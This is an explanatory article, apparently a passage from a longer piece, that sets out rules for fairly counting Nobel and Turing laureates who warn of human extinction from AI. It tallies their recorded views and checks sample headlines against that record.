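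Hart, an economist, may be a better authority on this statement than Glashow. He won his prize for work on contracts, including who should control a company when a contract doesn't cover what happens. Exame described the independent trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board, which is the sort of arrangement Hart studies. Glashow's work on the forces between particles has no obvious bearing on such arrangements. If the statement had been about whether AI will cause extinction, neither man's prize would have been very relevant.

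Reporters also leave laureates out. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* named two Turing laureates, Hinton and Bengio, as signers of the 2023 sentence, when at least four had signed. It also called Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the head of DeepMind. The head of DeepMind was Hassabis, who signed and later won a Nobel. A tally based on that article alone would include only two of the six signers who are now laureates.

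People also misread missing names. Futurism found it interesting that Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk hadn't signed the statement on superintelligence. But Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, and Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause. They may have declined because they run companies that want to build superintelligence, or because they disliked the wording. Their absence doesn't show that they think AI is safe. A laureate's absence shows even less, because nobody outside the campaign knows whether the organisers asked them to sign.

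Tables of p(doom) figures look more exact than lists of names. Four laureates tend to appear in them:

| Laureate | Usual entry | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% | The risk after allowing for other people's views, and before |
| Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome, including one that people cause with AI |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | A comparison: less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
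| Hassabis | Above 0% | A risk that he called "non-zero" |

All four entries date from 2023 or 2024. Averaging 15% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun gives about 12%, but that isn't the probability of any particular outcome. Bengio's figure covers disasters that people would survive. LeCun's seems to be a conversion of his remark about asteroids into a number. Hassabis's answer can't be included in the average, though it is compatible with any of the others.

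These tables also have a selection bias. They leave out laureates who have no figure to enter, whether because they think nobody can estimate the risk or because they have never considered it. Richard Sutton and Roger Penrose both have strong opinions about the future of AI but no p(doom).

### Two earlier attempts

Laureates had signed letters about contested science before, and critics had already identified some problems with counting them. In June 2016 Richard Roberts, who shared the 1993 medicine prize, published a letter in which 107 laureates asked Greenpeace to stop opposing genetically modified crops, especially Golden Rice, a variety meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. *107 Nobel laureates sign letter blasting Greenpeace over GMOs* (Achenbach, 2016) reported that Roberts counted 296 living laureates, so readers could calculate that about 36% had signed.

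Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, counted the signers by prize: 41 in medicine, 33 in chemistry, 24 in physics, 8 in economics and 1 in peace. He asked what they knew about agriculture and whether they had done any relevant research.

That was a good question, but the prize categories are a poor way to answer it. Many prizes in medicine and chemistry reward work on genes. Roberts won his for discovering that genes can be split into separate pieces. He is well placed to judge what genetic modification does to a plant's DNA, but he may not know much about farming.

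The letter also made several claims. The signers said that modified crops are as safe as others, that Golden Rice could prevent a great deal of death and disease, and that Greenpeace should change its campaign. They ended by asking how many poor people must die before we consider this a "crime against humanity". A molecular biologist is an expert on the first claim but has no special authority on the last, so sorting signers by field is useful only after separating the claims.

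The second precedent, *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), is a study of how expert the climate scientists on each side were. Anderegg, Prall and colleagues collected the names of 1,372 researchers from public documents. They classed researchers as "convinced by the evidence" if they had contributed to the IPCC's scientific report or signed a statement supporting its main conclusions, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed a statement strongly disagreeing with it. Three researchers met both criteria and were counted in both groups.

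Anderegg and colleagues then counted each person's climate papers and removed everyone with fewer than 20, which left 908 researchers. The unconvinced made up 2% of the 50 researchers with the most papers and 3% of the top 100.

The method improves on a petition by looking for names on both sides and applying one test of expertise to everybody. But Lawrence Bodenstein, in a letter to the journal, objected to using the number of publications as a measure of expertise. In another letter, Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected to using broad labels such as "sceptic" and "contrarian" for people with quite different views. Others called the published list of names a blacklist.

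The categories may also misstate some scientists' views, because a scientist can contribute to a report without agreeing with its conclusions, or sign a letter against a climate treaty while accepting that people are warming the planet. Nearly everyone in the study had taken a public position of some kind, so the percentages may not describe climate scientists who had kept quiet.

In this case, the scientists who made no public statement probably agreed. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked scientists directly, and 75 of the 77 actively publishing climate specialists who answered said that human activity was significantly changing global temperatures. The poll and the count of public statements gave very similar results, which is reassuring. But climate science is an easy test because almost all the scientists agree. When opinion is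 more evenly divided, a few misclassifications can change the result.

Ranking people by publications would also work badly for extinction risk, because people who think the risk is serious have a reason to write papers about it, and people who think it is science fiction usually write about something else. Bengio would rank as a much greater expert than LeCun, mainly because he is worried about the risk.

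### Rules for a fair count

The mistakes above suggest seven rules.

1. **Fix the proposition first.** The proposition here is that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that the danger is real enough to take seriously. A text about jobs, nuclear weapons or one company's conduct doesn't count as support for it.
2. **Fix the population and the date.** The count covers people alive on 5 December 2026 who hold a Nobel Prize in Physics or a Turing Award in their own name. The two prizes stay in separate columns.
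3. **Count each person once.** Someone who signs five letters is still one person. Hinton belongs in both columns, but only once in a combined total.
4. **Grade the endorsement.** A stated probability of extinction ranks above a statement that extinction is possible, which ranks above support for limits on advanced AI, which ranks above a signature on any other text about AI.
5. **Record field and interests.** Readers can then decide for themselves how much they matter.
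6. **Look for sceptics in the same way.** Whoever searches interviews for worried laureates has to search them for unworried ones too.
7. **Leave silence as unknown.** A laureate with no recorded view is neither a supporter nor an opponent.

The sixth rule is harder to follow than it looks, because sceptics have had far fewer statements to sign. LeCun, Sutton and Penrose gave their views in interviews, talks and books. A researcher who searched only the six joint statements would find a dozen laureates in physics and computing but no sceptics.

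The second rule requires a denominator. Nobel Prize Outreach's *All Nobel Prizes in Physics* lists 230 awards to 229 people up to 2025, because John Bardeen won twice. atom*innen's *Nobel Prize in Physics* lists 231 up to 2026, which includes Francis Halzen's prize but still counts Bardeen twice, so 230 people have won. About 70 of them are alive. The number of living laureates changes every year. Anthony Leggett, who shared the 2003 prize, died in March 2026, and Halzen joined the list in October.

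The Association for Computing Machinery has given the Turing Award to 81 people, about 50 of whom are alive. This estimate doesn't have to be exact, because six laureates are 13% of 45, 12% of 50 and 11% of 55.

### The tally

These are the physics laureates with a relevant public record:

| Laureate | Field and interests | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI; left Google in 2023 | Probability of extinction | Usually 10–20% |
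| Wilczek | Particle physics; served on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board | Extinction possible | Co-wrote a 2014 article |
| Hopfield | Physics of neural networks | Limits on AI | Pause letter, Red Lines call |
| Mather | Cosmology | Limits on AI | Statement on Superintelligence |
| Parisi | Disordered materials | Limits on AI | Red Lines call |
| Glashow | Particle physics | Other signature | Statement on Anthropic |
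| Penrose | Mathematical physics | Sceptic | Denies that computers can be intelligent; called a takeover "unreal" in 1995 |

Brian Schmidt took part in the Vatican meeting but isn't in the table, because attending a meeting is weaker evidence of endorsement than signing its declaration. Adding him would raise the loosest count by one.

The Turing laureates look rather different:

| Laureate | Field and interests | Grade | Basis |
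|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | As above | Probability of extinction | As above |
| Bengio | Machine learning; founded LawZero | Extinction possible | 2023 sentence |
| Barto | Reinforcement learning; retired | Extinction possible | 2023 sentence |
| Hellman | Cryptography; retired | Extinction possible | 2023 sentence |
| Sifakis | Verification | Extinction possible | 2023 sentence |
| Yao | Theory of computation | Extinction possible | Co-wrote a 2024 article |
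| Pearl | Causal reasoning | Other signature | Statement on Anthropic |
| LeCun | Machine learning; founded AMI Labs | Sceptic | Not worried "at all" |
| Sutton | Reinforcement learning; founded Oak Lab | Sceptic | Rejects the warning, but expects AI to take over |

The number of laureates who "warn" depends on which grades someone accepts. Each row below includes the people in the rows above it, apart from the last two:

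| Rule | Physics (about 70 living) | Turing (about 50 living) | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: has stated a probability of extinction | 1 (1%) | 1 (2%) | 1 |
| Middle: has said or signed that extinction is possible | 2 (3%) | 6 (12%) | 7 |
| Wider: or supports limits on advanced AI | 5 (7%) | 6 (12%) | 10 |
| Loose: or has signed any of the joint statements | 6 (9%) | 7 (14%) | 12 |
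| Sceptics | 1 (1%) | 2 (4%) | 3 |
| No relevant view found | About 63 | About 41 | About 104 |

A writer can accurately count one laureate or twelve, depending on the rule. Under the strict rule, only Hinton qualifies, and only just. His 2025 estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity assumed that somebody builds superintelligence first, and on Newsnight he was judging another person's figure. If the strict rule required an unconditional, dated forecast in the laureate's own words, the count might well be zero.

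The strict rule also excludes Bengio, who is plainly very worried, because his 20% estimate was for catastrophe. This makes the rule a bad measure of how many laureates are concerned, but it is the right rule for checking a headline that contains a percentage.

The middle rule seems the fairest for claims about extinction, since it requires only that people have said what the headline attributes to them. It still involves some judgment. Wilczek's article is twelve years old, and a count that began in 2023 would leave him out. Yao was one of more than twenty authors. Barto signed before he won his prize and has not repeated the point about extinction as prominently since. Excluding all three would reduce the count from two physics laureates and six Turing laureates to one and four.

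Changing the proposition would move people between columns. If it were "AI will probably take power from humans permanently", Sutton would move from sceptic to supporter, and most of those who signed the 2023 sentence would move to "unknown".

### Reading the percentages

This tally counts recorded views rather than poll responses, so its percentages are easy to misuse. Of about 50 living Turing laureates, six have said, or signed a statement saying, that extinction is possible, two have rejected the warning, and the rest have no recorded view. A sceptic could report that only 12% of Turing laureates are worried, while a campaigner could leave out those with no recorded view and report 75%, or six of the remaining eight.

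We can say only that the true share of the whole group lies between 12%, if none of the 42 others agrees, and 96%, if all of them do. (The 42 include Pearl, whose signature was about Anthropic.) The range is even wider for physics laureates. The counts are also minimums, since we may have missed a name on the long signatory lists or an interview that few people noticed.

The results suggest that worry is more common, or at least more public, among Turing laureates than among physics laureates. This may be because people who know about computing pay more attention to the question, or because organisers of AI statements have more contacts in computer science.

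Other campaigns give some idea of how many laureates will sign when they are asked. The web page *Longest Lived Nobel PRIZE Laureates* counts 1,000 Nobel laureates in all fields after the 2026 prizes, 688 of them dead, so about 312 are alive. The Lindau recommendations on nuclear weapons have 129 laureates behind them, or about 41%. The letter on modified crops had 36%. By comparison:

| Statement on AI | Nobel laureates with a prize of their own | Share of about 312 |
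|---|---|---|
| "We Must Act Now" | Up to 16 | 5% |
| Red Lines call | 9 | 3% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 4 | 1% |
| Sentence on extinction | 2 | 0.6% |
| Statement on Anthropic | 2 | 0.6% |

The comparison shows that a list of five or ten Nobel laureates is short. It doesn't show that laureates are ten times as worried about nuclear weapons as about AI, because Roberts and the Lindau organisers set out to collect laureates, while most of the AI campaigns wanted a mixture of scientists, politicians and celebrities. An organisation that wanted to know what laureates think about extinction could write to all 312, ask them one clear question, and publish how many agreed, disagreed and didn't reply.

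Until somebody does, the tally can at least be used to check particular headlines:

| Headline | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| "Nobel laureates warn AI could cause human extinction" | True of three known laureates: Hinton, Wilczek and Hassabis |
| "Turing Award winners warn AI could cause human extinction" | True of six |
| "Fifteen Nobel and Turing winners warn of extinction" | False if it refers to the Red Lines call, which has twelve and doesn't mention extinction |
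| "Nobel-winning physicists put the risk at 10 to 20%" | True only of Hinton, who is a computer scientist |
| "Turing Award winners dismiss fears of extinction" | True of LeCun and Sutton, though Sutton expects AI to replace us as the most powerful beings on Earth |
| "Most laureates fear extinction from AI" | Nobody knows |
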